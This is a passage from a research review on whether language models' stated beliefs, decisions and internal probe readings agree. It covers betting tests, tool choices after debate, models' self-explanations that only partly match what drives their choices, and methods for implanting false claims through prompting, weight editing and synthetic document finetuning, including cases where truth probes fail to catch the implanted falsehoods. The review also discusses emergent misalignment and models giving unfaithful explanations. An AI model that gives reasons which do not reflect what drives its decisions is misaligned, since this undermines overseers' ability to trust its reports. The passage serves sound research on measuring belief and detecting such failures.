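A preference for or against treatment can't explain the gap. The stated probability is the same for all 200 patients, so an agent that believed this probability would be equally likely to treat each of them. For this argument, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the agent's utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with any belief, because the agent might like treating the patients it chose to treat.

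However, an agent can fail this condition without misreporting anything. It may reason from scratch in each context and reach a slightly different credence, as the models that Smolin and Wilder studied often did. That variation alone would mean the decision contains some information that the stated probability lacks. A failure therefore shows that the stated probability doesn't fully capture whatever guides the decision, but not that the agent is hiding its view.

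**Monotonicity** means that choices shift in order as the stated probability rises. If the agent can only treat or not treat, the share it treats must not fall. If it can also defer the decision, the researcher has to allow for the possibility that deferring is partly like treating. She gives "treat" a score of 1 and "don't treat" a score of 0, then looks for a score for "defer" that makes the average rise at every step. In this invented example, she can find one:

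| Stated probability | Treats | Defers | Doesn't treat | Average score if "defer" counts as 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.77 |

The smallest step, about 0.31, is the margin by which the agent passes. In practice, the tester would also try the other ways of assigning 0 and 1 to the actions. If every assignment produces a fall, no nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have made the choices.

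Yamin and colleagues proved that data of this kind can test only sufficiency and monotonicity. An agent that meets both conditions is indistinguishable, on those cases, from a nearly rational agent that believes what it reports. They describe this as failing to refute the report rather than proving it, since a sophisticated deceiver could pass. An agent that treated every patient could also pass, because a decision that never varies provides no information. Researchers therefore need cases difficult enough that the agent's decisions vary.

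### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues tested four settings. Two used records of patients with possible structural heart disease or diabetes, and two used simulated children who had a fever or were brought in for crying. For each of 200 patients per setting, they asked a model how likely the condition was and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The table shows the results averaged over the four settings.

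| Model | Reduction in error from also knowing the decision (95% interval) | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 |

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the sufficiency condition on a statistical measure of dependence, and recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help. Nine combinations clearly met the monotonicity condition, and six were consistent with its weaker form, in which choices may stay the same but never shift the wrong way. Only Llama on fever violated it. Stated probabilities therefore seem to guide these models' decisions, but they don't seem to capture everything that influences them.

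Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is true on average but not for heart disease. There, knowing the decision reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 16% in the worked example. On diabetes, the reduction was about 30% for Llama and less than 1% for the others. Researchers therefore can't assume that an agent's stated probabilities are equally informative on every subject.

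They also told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error, the measure behind the Brier score. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's stated probabilities changed about as much as they did when the ordinary question was repeated, while Llama's changed substantially more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek may already have been reporting what they believed, or an imaginary incentive may make no difference to them.

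A model can do well on these tests and still give inconsistent probabilities. If half of a group of patients exercise, and a model puts the risk of diabetes at 20% for those who do and 60% for those who don't, it should give a risk of 40% for a patient from this group whose habits it doesn't know. Yamin and colleagues found that models typically departed from this rule by much more than ordinary statistical predictors did, and that models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably follow it more closely.

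A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that turns such failures into a guaranteed profit for an opponent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 14 related questions about a stock, repeated for 100 combinations of stock and day. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% in only six of the 100 cases. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%, so the answers are incoherent, though only slightly.

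Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that words and decisions agree more closely in newer models. Their method, which infers a single credence from a model's answers, builds in both conditions. With the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, it could predict decisions from stated probabilities and vice versa. The predictions remained accurate for whole subjects and ways of describing the payoffs that were not used to fit it. Adding a second hidden quantity didn't improve them. This is the best evidence so far that one credence-like quantity can explain both what a model says and what it chooses, though only in one-off decisions.

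Even when an agent's stated confidence matches its choices, it may not measure how likely the agent thinks its answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The ratings were more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. In the lightning experiment, a drop in confidence might therefore mean that the agent has become less willing to stand by its answer, not that it thinks lightning is less likely to strike twice.

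### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a much larger gap. They did assume a utility, which they stated in the prompt, and first checked that models could apply it. They gave each model $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at 25%. An agent that maximises its expected wealth should bet it all on heads, and one with logarithmic utility should bet about $33. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models did this perfectly, and only Gemma 2 ever bet on the wrong side.

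They then used real forecasting questions, such as whether a leading AI company would earn at least $100 billion in 2027. They asked each model for its own probability, then showed it the market's and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of a model's bets were on the side its stated probability favoured, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. The bets were more consistent with one another, as each model chose the same side under both utilities about 90% of the time.

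The models may have learned something from the market price, which could explain small bets but not bets on the wrong side. If a model's stated probability is 70% and the market's is 50%, moving part of the way towards the market would leave the model at, say, 60%, which is still a reason to bet on "yes". A model might instead confuse a likely event with an underpriced one, although most models avoided this mistake with the coin. A new prompt may also have led the models to approach the question differently, which is more plausible for an uncertain forecast than for a coin.

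Pal and colleagues found better agreement between models' confidence and their actions in two situations closer to an agent's ordinary work. Models that could look up answers to trivia questions generally searched more often when their confidence was low, though for some models the relationship was close to zero. When a user said an answer was wrong, models were moderately more likely to keep it if they had been confident in it. Across the seven models, agreement between confidence and action had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with task performance but only 0.17 with calibration, so a model whose stated probabilities match how often it is right may still not act in line with them.

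All seven models are now old, and Smolin and Wilder found that describing a choice as a bet distorted weaker models' decisions much more than those of the strongest. The size of the gap Pal and colleagues found may therefore be a poor guide to current agents. Their method of comparing confidence with searching is still useful for other studies, because an agent's decision to check something is a natural sign that it is unsure.

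### Tool choices after a debate

Pal and colleagues compared words with actions at one point in time. Geng and colleagues measured whether they change together, which is closer to the lightning experiment. Their agents stated an opinion and, in a separate task, chose among tools that implied one, as booking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. GPT-5-mini classified each choice by the position it reflected. Some agents then took part in the ten-round debates, while others read up to 80,000 words of political writing. The table gives the percentage of answers and tool choices that changed.

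| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: tool choice | Reading: stated belief | Reading: tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

If the two measures detected the same change, the models whose answers shifted most should also be the ones whose choices shifted most. For debate, the rank correlation across the four models is 0.8, because only Claude and DeepSeek swap places between the two rankings. For reading, it is 0.43 across six models.

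So few models can't establish much. Four of the 24 possible orderings of four models give a correlation of at least 0.8, so chance alone would produce one that high one time in six. With six models, chance would produce a correlation of 0.43 or more about one time in five. The debate correlation would also fall to 0.4 if Claude and GPT-OSS-120B swapped ranks, and Claude's stated beliefs shifted only half a percentage point more than GPT-OSS-120B's.

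Even a perfect correlation would not settle the main question of whether a changed answer predicts a changed tool choice, because these percentages are totals. An agent that changed 40 of 100 answers and 40 of 100 tool choices might have changed them on the same 40 questions or on different ones. The researcher has to compare answers and choices question by question.

Other results from the same study suggest that different things influence a model's answers and its tool choices. The persuasion technique that one model used on another affected how often GPT-5 and Claude changed their answers, but had no detectable effect on their tool choices. Stated beliefs shifted in the early rounds and then levelled off, while changes in tool choice kept growing, so the gap between the two depends partly on when the researcher stops the conversation.

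The tool choices also leave Ramsey's problem unsolved. An agent that starts booking vegan restaurants may have changed its mind about a fact, such as how much animals suffer, or it may care more about suffering it already believed in. To separate these explanations, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) combines a model's stated beliefs with an estimate of its utilities, then divides the harm from bad decisions into a part due to false beliefs and a part due to misaligned preferences.

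The researcher could adapt Yamin and colleagues' test to the lightning experiment. One mast gives only one true-or-false outcome, which isn't enough to check whether the agent's decisions carry extra information about the truth, so she would need a few hundred masts and records of which ones lightning later hit again. Before and after the dispute, she would ask for the probability of another strike in one copy of the conversation and for a decision about the rod in another. If the dispute lowered the stated probabilities but the agent kept ordering rods for the same masts, the dispute probably didn't affect whatever guides its decisions. If the probabilities and decisions both changed, and the decisions still followed the probabilities, she would have much better evidence of a change in belief.

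### The reasons an agent gives

An agent may act consistently and still be wrong about why. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had eight versions of four models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. From 400 training problems, Freedman and Toni estimated how heavily a model weighted each attribute:

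log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ βₖ dₖ

where dₖ is the number of levels by which option A is better on attribute k, and βₖ is its weight. For example, let the weights be 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for durability, with β₀ at zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability but two levels worse on safety, the total is 1.2 + 0.4 − 1.8 = −0.2. The model should slightly favour B, and safety is the attribute that contributes most to that choice.

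On new problems, these weights predicted 80.4% of choices, but the most important attribute according to the weights matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches were near-ties, and when one attribute clearly dominated, the mismatch rate fell to 11%. To test which attribute had more influence on the decision, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the two differed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute inferred from past choices changed the decision in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named, so the model's past choices were the better guide to what drove its decision.

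Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", a stable pattern in a model's choices that its own explanations only partly reveal. The word "belief" needs care, because a heavy weight on safety could reflect either the belief that safer drugs lead to better outcomes or simply a preference for safety. The experiment does give a reason not to rely on an agent's explanation of its own choice. If the agent leaves the rod off the mast and says that lightning never strikes twice, the researcher should check whether changing the price of the rod would have changed the decision.

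### Training models to act on what they say

Training can narrow the gap between a model's statements and its decisions. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) worked with six small models of 2 to 12 billion parameters. They first asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, from the evidence alone. In a new context, they added the penalty for each kind of mistake and asked for both a probability and a decision. The threshold formula uses these penalties to identify the one action that fits the stated probability.

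When asked for a direct answer, every model made decisions that contradicted its stated probability a quarter to a half of the time. The stated probability also shifted when the prompt mentioned how bad a mistake would be, by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. This shift is the more serious problem for measuring belief, because a student's chance of dropping out doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be, and philosophers take variation with the stakes as a sign that an attitude is acceptance rather than belief. In the lightning experiment, a researcher who mentions the price of the mast before asking for a probability may get a different number than they otherwise would.

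Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then trained each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the action that followed from them, rather than on the correct outcomes. Training for direct answers cut the shift in probabilities caused by costs to between 0.02 and 0.12, even on subjects the models hadn't trained on. It also reduced contradictory decisions, but they remained at 16% to 43% when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance policy. The models learned to keep their probabilities steady more thoroughly than they learned the decision rule.

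In another test, the researchers withheld one or both costs, so the probability alone could not determine the decision. Untrained models asked for a direct answer correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. An agent that decides anyway may be assuming its own costs, and a researcher who assumes different costs when working backwards from the decision will infer the wrong credence.

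This kind of training makes later tests harder to interpret. The models wrote their probability and decision in the same response, so a trained model could pass by applying the formula to whatever number it had just written. Cronbach and Meehl's point about coaching applies here. A researcher studying such an agent should ask for the probability in a separate context and include decisions whose costs nobody has stated, such as what to tell the hiker looking for shelter.

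## Studies that compare probes with behaviour in the same models

Five recent studies used both linear probes and behavioural tests on the same models, providing the most direct evidence on convergent validity. Results from the two methods usually agree on which kinds of training change a model most, but agree much less closely on individual claims. Two of the studies also have conflicting results on whether a prompt alone can change a probe's reading.

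### Implanting false claims

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time, and measured how deeply it believed each. The claims had four levels of plausibility.

| Level | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
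| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

The researchers wrote several paragraphs of background for each claim, describing a world in which it was true, and implanted the claim in three ways. For prompting, they had Anthropic's Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) and kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected parameters so that, for example, "the best temperature for baking a cake" leads to "450°F" instead of "350°F". For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook pages and other documents that presuppose the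 claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To test generality, they gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. After implanting the higher baking temperature, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A judge model classified each reply as fitting the false claim or the true one. The researchers discarded unclear replies, so hedged replies would be left out of the results instead of being counted as undecided.

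The robustness tests challenged the model on the claim. In one, the model read a prompt stating that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In others, it had to find the error in a passage that stated the claim, or hold its position for four turns while a second model pointed out contradictions.

Both prompted and document-trained models used the false claims in their work, except the egregious ones. Under pressure, the prompted models often abandoned the claims, while the document-trained models kept most of them. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022. When warned about finetuning, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it, but the document-trained model repeated the false claim and gave the vote as 52% to 48%.

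A standard truth probe did not detect this difference. Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then used it to classify the false and correct answers to questions about each implanted claim. They counted it as a success when the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct one as false. Both prompting and document training had high success rates, again except on the most egregious claims. A researcher using only this probe would have concluded that a well-written prompt changes a model's beliefs in much the same way as training on 40,000 documents.

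Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models didn't genuinely believe the claims. The models dropped the claims when challenged, but this isn't enough to establish the conclusion, because a model could believe a claim on the evidence of a prompt and then reasonably drop the claim when told to distrust what it had learned. Another of their results makes the conclusion more convincing. A model openly told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but badly when asked to examine its reasoning. The prompted models behaved similarly, which fits acceptance better than belief.

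The document-trained beliefs survived arguments well, but Slocum and colleagues found that they weakened substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A search that returned the false account moved a model that hadn't been trained on the documents about as far toward the false belief. An agent that can look things up may therefore lose an implanted belief that it would have kept through a long debate.

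### A probe designed to find a difference

A standard probe can show that implanted claims resemble true statements more than false ones, but another direction in the activations might still separate implanted claims from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues searched for such a direction with what they call an adversarial probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true claims served as a control, because without them the probe could succeed just by detecting that the model had learned a claim from synthetic documents.

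This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the document-trained claims, it missed all claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

| Method | Uses the claim in tasks | Keeps it under pressure | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not | Usually "true" | Usually catches it |
| Weight editing | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom "true" | Usually catches it |
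| Document finetuning | Usually | Usually | Usually "true" | Misses the most plausible claims |

Both the adversarial probe and the pressure tests distinguish prompted claims from genuine knowledge. But the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe flags. When Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into simpler features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to words that mark something as normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents described their contents as surprising far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have detected the tone of the text in which the model first encountered a claim. The probe's failures are more informative. When it fails, a determined search has found no usable difference between a plausible implanted falsehood and a known fact, although a probe trained on more topics might find one.

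Plausibility explains much of the agreement between the probes and the behavioural tests. The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well training on documents would implant it, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. This is consistent with both methods measuring belief, since people also accept plausible claims more readily, but also with the probe measuring plausibility. A better test would compare equally plausible claims, some of which the model has come to believe and some of which it hasn't.

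Behavioural tests also gave conflicting results. A model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number fixed. Greater diversity barely changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the tests of generality. A model can therefore get the maximum score on direct questions about a claim and still fail to connect the claim with much else that it knows.

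### Giving a model a character

Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether a model that role-plays a person, such as Charles Darwin, comes to believe what that person believed. They used ten historical figures and five typical members of an era, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each, they compared falsehoods that the person would have accepted with falsehoods on the same topics that the person would have rejected. The second group is a check on discriminant validity, because if a method only made the model more willing to affirm anything false, the model would affirm more statements from both groups.

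The researchers changed the models in five ways. The mildest were a system prompt describing the character and a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character. They also finetuned models on 300 answers written in character. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, taught a model to follow a short description of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on reflections written as that character.

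The fifth method produced emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on narrowly harmful examples makes it harmful on unrelated subjects too. Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned a Llama model on bad medical advice. It then gave misaligned replies to 6% of open-ended, non-medical questions, up from none before finetuning.

In one behavioural test, the researchers inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They counted how often the model defended the claim. In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and counted how often the model reasoned from it. The table shows the main results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probe lift is the rise in a false claim's probe score, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

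| Training | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on a persona | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The persona row is good evidence that a model can adopt a character without adopting its beliefs. These models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time, yet their probe results barely changed. When challenged, they defended the character's false beliefs 14% of the time, and they often backed down while still speaking in character. They defended falsehoods the character would have rejected only 0.5% of the time, so the 14% does reflect something specific to the character's beliefs. After Open Character Training, the two rates were 62% and 13.5%.

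The other two rows are harder to compare. The +0.12 for Open Character Training appears elsewhere in the study as the amount by which accepted falsehoods rose more than rejected ones at layer 30. At layer 56, which Sturgeon and colleagues used for emergent misalignment, that difference was +0.20, while for persona finetuning it was close to zero. The two rows also cover different claims, one set from past eras and the other including Holocaust denial and praise for dictators.

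In the last row, the lift of +0.28 is an average over only the two categories of claim that moved most, whereas the behavioural rates cover all 13 categories, including ordinary facts. The published lifts for all 13 average about +0.11, roughly the same as for Open Character Training. The probe results therefore separate emergent misalignment and Open Character Training from persona finetuning, but they don't show that emergent misalignment changes a model's beliefs more broadly than Open Character Training does.

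The behavioural result for emergent misalignment also fails a discriminant test. These models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including errors about everyday facts that the training shouldn't have made more attractive. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as general rigidity, but the models were more rigid about falsehoods than about truths, defending 56% and 35% of them respectively. Untrained models defended truths more often than falsehoods.

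When models were trained on equal numbers of examples, the probe and the behavioural test agreed in one comparison but not in another. With 7,049 examples each, a Llama model trained on bad medical advice had a probe lift of +0.44 and defended 46% of its false claims, while one trained to speak as Ada Lovelace had a lift of +0.17 and defended 3%. With 4,000 examples on a smaller Qwen model, the lifts were +0.03 for emergent misalignment and +0.07 for the character, while the defence rates were 41% and 10%. The probe showed almost no change in either Qwen model, although behaviour changed a lot in the first and little in the second.

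### What retraining the probe does

Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes after finetuning because finetuning can rotate the truth direction. Persona finetuning rotated it only slightly (the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 at layer 30), while Open Character Training rotated it even more than emergent misalignment did (0.40 at layer 56). They trained the new probes on ordinary true and false statements and excluded the disputed claims, so the probes couldn't learn the correct labels for those claims.

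This is a sensible procedure, but for Open Character Training the size of the measured shift depends heavily on which parts of the probe the researcher replaces. At layer 56, the scores of accepted falsehoods rose by 0.20 more than those of rejected ones with a retrained probe, but by only 0.04 more with the original probe and its original scale. The difference was 0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction but recalculated the averages that define 0 and 1. All three differences have the same sign, so the shift is probably real.

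Open Character Training also made the model deny modern facts that people in the character's era rejected. It did so 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model. The retrained probe gave these facts lower scores, consistent with the behaviour, but the original probe did not confirm this. For emergent misalignment, the choice of probe matters less to the conclusion. On claims denying historical atrocities, for instance, the lift in Llama was 0.48 with the original probe and 0.29 with a retrained one.

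### Why prompts moved one probe and barely moved the other

Slocum and colleagues found that prompting could make a probe classify a falsehood as true. Sturgeon and colleagues concluded that prompting changes what a model says but has little effect on its internal representation of truth. These findings conflict, although both studies used Llama 3.3 70B and logistic probes.

The most likely explanation is the difference in prompts. In the earlier study, the prompt contained arguments for the specific claim that the researchers later scored. In the later one, the researchers told the model that it was Darwin, writing cautious scientific prose in Victorian England, and the model had to infer that Darwin would have believed in an ether that carries light. Schouten and colleagues found that probe readings respond to earlier text, even when it is irrelevant, so a direct assertion could plausibly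 have a much larger effect than a character description.

The probes also differed in training data and layer. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on question-and-answer pairs in a chat format, much like the items they scored. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements and then applied it to a chat. They read layer 56 because the probe failed to transfer to chat at earlier layers, while Slocum and colleagues read layer 35.

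Scoring could widen the gap further, because the number of claims classified as true can change a lot when the average score changes little. If ten false claims each score 0.47 and a prompt raises every score by 0.05, all ten cross the 0.5 threshold for being classified as true, but the average rises by only 0.05. This could easily matter for the historical claims, which averaged 0.43 after persona finetuning. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Slocum and colleagues also required the probe to classify the correct answer as false, and a uniform rise in scores wouldn't achieve that.

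Sturgeon and colleagues report that rescoring their statements with the earlier method did not significantly change their results. The appendix they cite for this describes retrained probes, not the rescoring, so readers cannot easily check how much the method mattered.

The persona prompts did lower the probe's raw scores for every kind of statement, including plainly true ones, but they lowered the scores least for falsehoods that the character would have accepted. Whether this counts as a change depends on whether one looks at a claim's own score or compares it with the scores of other claims.

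A fairly small experiment could settle the matter. A researcher could take one claim, such as the existence of the ether, and give the model either a prompt that argues for it or a prompt that only says "you are Charles Darwin". She would apply both probes and both scoring rules to each. The lightning experiment is closer to the first prompt, because its context contains forty turns of argument about the claim being measured. A standard probe's output should therefore change even if the agent would drop the new view as soon as someone questioned it.

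The behavioural results are more consistent, as prompted models were poor at defending false claims in both studies. Sturgeon and colleagues found that defence rates rose with the depth of training, so models with only a persona prompt defended fewer claims than finetuned ones.

### Agreement on individual claims

Comparing training methods involves only a few averages, and many differences between the models could make those averages correlate. A stricter test is whether, within one model, the claims with higher probe scores are also the ones the model defends. Sturgeon and colleagues ran this test on 1,800 pairs, each consisting of a historical claim and a persona-finetuned model.

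The correlation between probe score and defence was 0.21, and it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters. The model defended a claim about 7% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below the mean, and about 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. That difference is useful, but a correlation of 0.21 means that the probe score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in defence.

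Plausible claims might both get higher scores and be easier to defend. To reduce this confound, Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the analysis using how much training had changed each score, and the correlation fell only to 0.15. However, they used scores from layer 30, and a separate check had shown that their plain-text probe performed at chance on chat-formatted statements around that layer. A poor probe usually weakens a correlation, so the true relationship might be stronger, but what the layer-30 score measures is also less clear.

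Under emergent misalignment, probe scores no longer correlated with behaviour within each category of claim (correlation −0.05). Across the 13 categories, those with larger probe lifts tended to have somewhat higher defence rates (correlation 0.47), but with so few categories this could be chance. Probe lift was unrelated to how often the model reasoned from the claims. If nearly every claim has a high behavioural score, there is little variation left for a probe to predict.

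Dies and colleagues tested a different prediction, about how firmly a model holds a belief. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The Oslo belief is then more fragile, even though a probe gives both true statements the same score. They measure this with a quantity called graded belief stability:

γ(P) = number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t, divided by the number of statements x

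P is the belief being tested, and x is each other statement on the same subject that the model believes or suspends judgement about. The researchers estimate Pr(P | x) by applying a probe to a sentence of the form "Given x, P". The threshold t is the lowest probability that the probe assigned to any statement it classified as believed. If the probability of the model's belief about Oslo stays above t for 70 of 100 other statements, the belief's stability is 0.7.

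For the behavioural test, they paired beliefs that had similar probe probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then disagreed with it three times, recording the probability u of its original answer at each stage. Movement is the average size of the change:

M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3

If u goes from 0.90 to 0.70, back up to 0.80 and then down to 0.60, M is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. If u falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.75 over three steps, M is 0.05.

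The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. This is encouraging, because the researchers made the prediction from activations and tested it on conversations that they had not used in the calculation. But the effect is small, with a median difference in M between 0.011 and 0.026, depending on the subject. Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero, and one was entirely below it. The 36 results are also not independent, since the models come from four families and answered questions from the same three datasets.

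Movement in either direction counts towards M, so a model that became more confident when challenged would score as less steady. The study therefore doesn't show that unstable beliefs are more likely to flip. The main analysis also included only beliefs on which the model's first answer agreed with the probe. This makes sense for studying stability, but it means the analysis can't show how often probes and answers disagree. Dies and colleagues found weaker and less consistent associations with behaviour when they used a mass-mean probe, so the result also depends on the choice of probe.

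### The same total from different changes

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) shows how two methods can give consistent summary scores but conflicting evidence about what changed. The paper studies a side effect of synthetic document finetuning. The documents often mention invented companies, drugs and people, and a model trained on them starts to treat made-up things as real, even those absent from the documents.

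They attribute the damage to training a model that its developers have already taught to be an assistant. Their alternative, grafting, starts with the model as it was before that stage. They train it on the documents and add the resulting parameter changes to the finished assistant.

To measure stated belief, they had the model complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and recorded the probability it gave to "real". They also trained truth probes on unrelated facts and applied them to statements that a thing exists. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between real things and made-up ones. A larger gap means the model distinguishes them better.

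| Model | Training | Gap in stated belief | Gap in probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | None | 87 | 30 |
| | Usual method | 31 | 10 |
| | Grafting | 70 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 78 | 29 |
| | Usual method | 23 | 11 |
| | Grafting | 66 | 21 |

Both methods rank the models in the same order and show that grafting does less damage than the usual training. But they differ on why the gap between real and made-up things narrowed. In the Qwen models' stated answers, it narrowed because the model gave made-up things a higher probability of being real, averaging 59% after the usual training compared with 23% after grafting. In the probe readings, it narrowed mostly because the probability for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the probability for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

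Part of the change in the probe readings may come from the probe itself. On the Qwen model with the usual training, a probe from the untrained model became worse at separating real things from fictional ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. On Llama, the probe still ranked most things correctly, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.84 before, but the gap between average readings shrank by more than half. A researcher who reported only the ranking would conclude that little had changed, even though the model's stated answers had changed greatly.

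In the same experiments, the models' stated beliefs and behaviour also disagreed. Nutter and colleagues used documents that described an assistant with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself or bringing up animal welfare. Grafted Llama models were slightly more likely than conventionally trained ones to say that the invented things in the documents were real (98% compared with 95%), but they showed the habit much less, scoring 43 out of 100 compared with 75. A second stage of training, on conversations, reduced the difference to about two points. A model can apparently learn the facts in a set of documents without adopting the behaviour they describe, so tests of belief and tests of behaviour are poor substitutes for each other.

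### From a decoded belief to a choice

The remaining study comes closest to testing an agent that gradually learns about its situation and acts on what it has learned. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model isn't told how much the user cares about each of these, but after every round it is shown which flight the user prefers and can revise its estimate of the user's priorities.

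This task has a mathematically correct solution. An ideal assistant starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. The researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. One had learned from the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and the other from the flights the user wanted. They used linear probes to decode each model's belief about the user's preferences before the last round.

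| Measure | Trained on the ideal assistant | Trained on the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the ideal assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Distance of the decoded belief from the ideal one (0 is identical) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy when the researchers edit the belief (50% is chance) | 77% | 52% |
| Matches when a formula uses the decoded belief | 86% | 78% |

The model with the better decoded beliefs also made the better recommendations, so the methods agree about which model is more Bayesian. But from case to case, a decoded belief closer to the ideal one did not predict better probabilities for the three flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that this doesn't make belief irrelevant, because a model with a perfect belief can still have trouble when two flights are almost equally good.

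They then edited the beliefs by averaging activations from cases in which the user clearly cared about one feature, such as price, and blending that average into the model's activations in a new case. If the model used its belief, its recommendation should change when the ideal assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on the ideal assistant did this 77% of the time, with both kinds of case weighted equally. The other model was close to chance, even though a probe could decode a fairly good belief from it. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect.

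The same difference appears in the last row of the table, for which the researchers chose flights by applying the expected-utility formula to each model's decoded belief. These choices were barely better than the first model's own recommendations but nine percentage points better than the second's, so the second model's activations contained useful information about the user that didn't affect its choices. This is the clearest case in these studies of a probe successfully reading a belief that the model hardly acts on. Even in the first model, the belief remained readable in the upper layers, where editing it had no effect.

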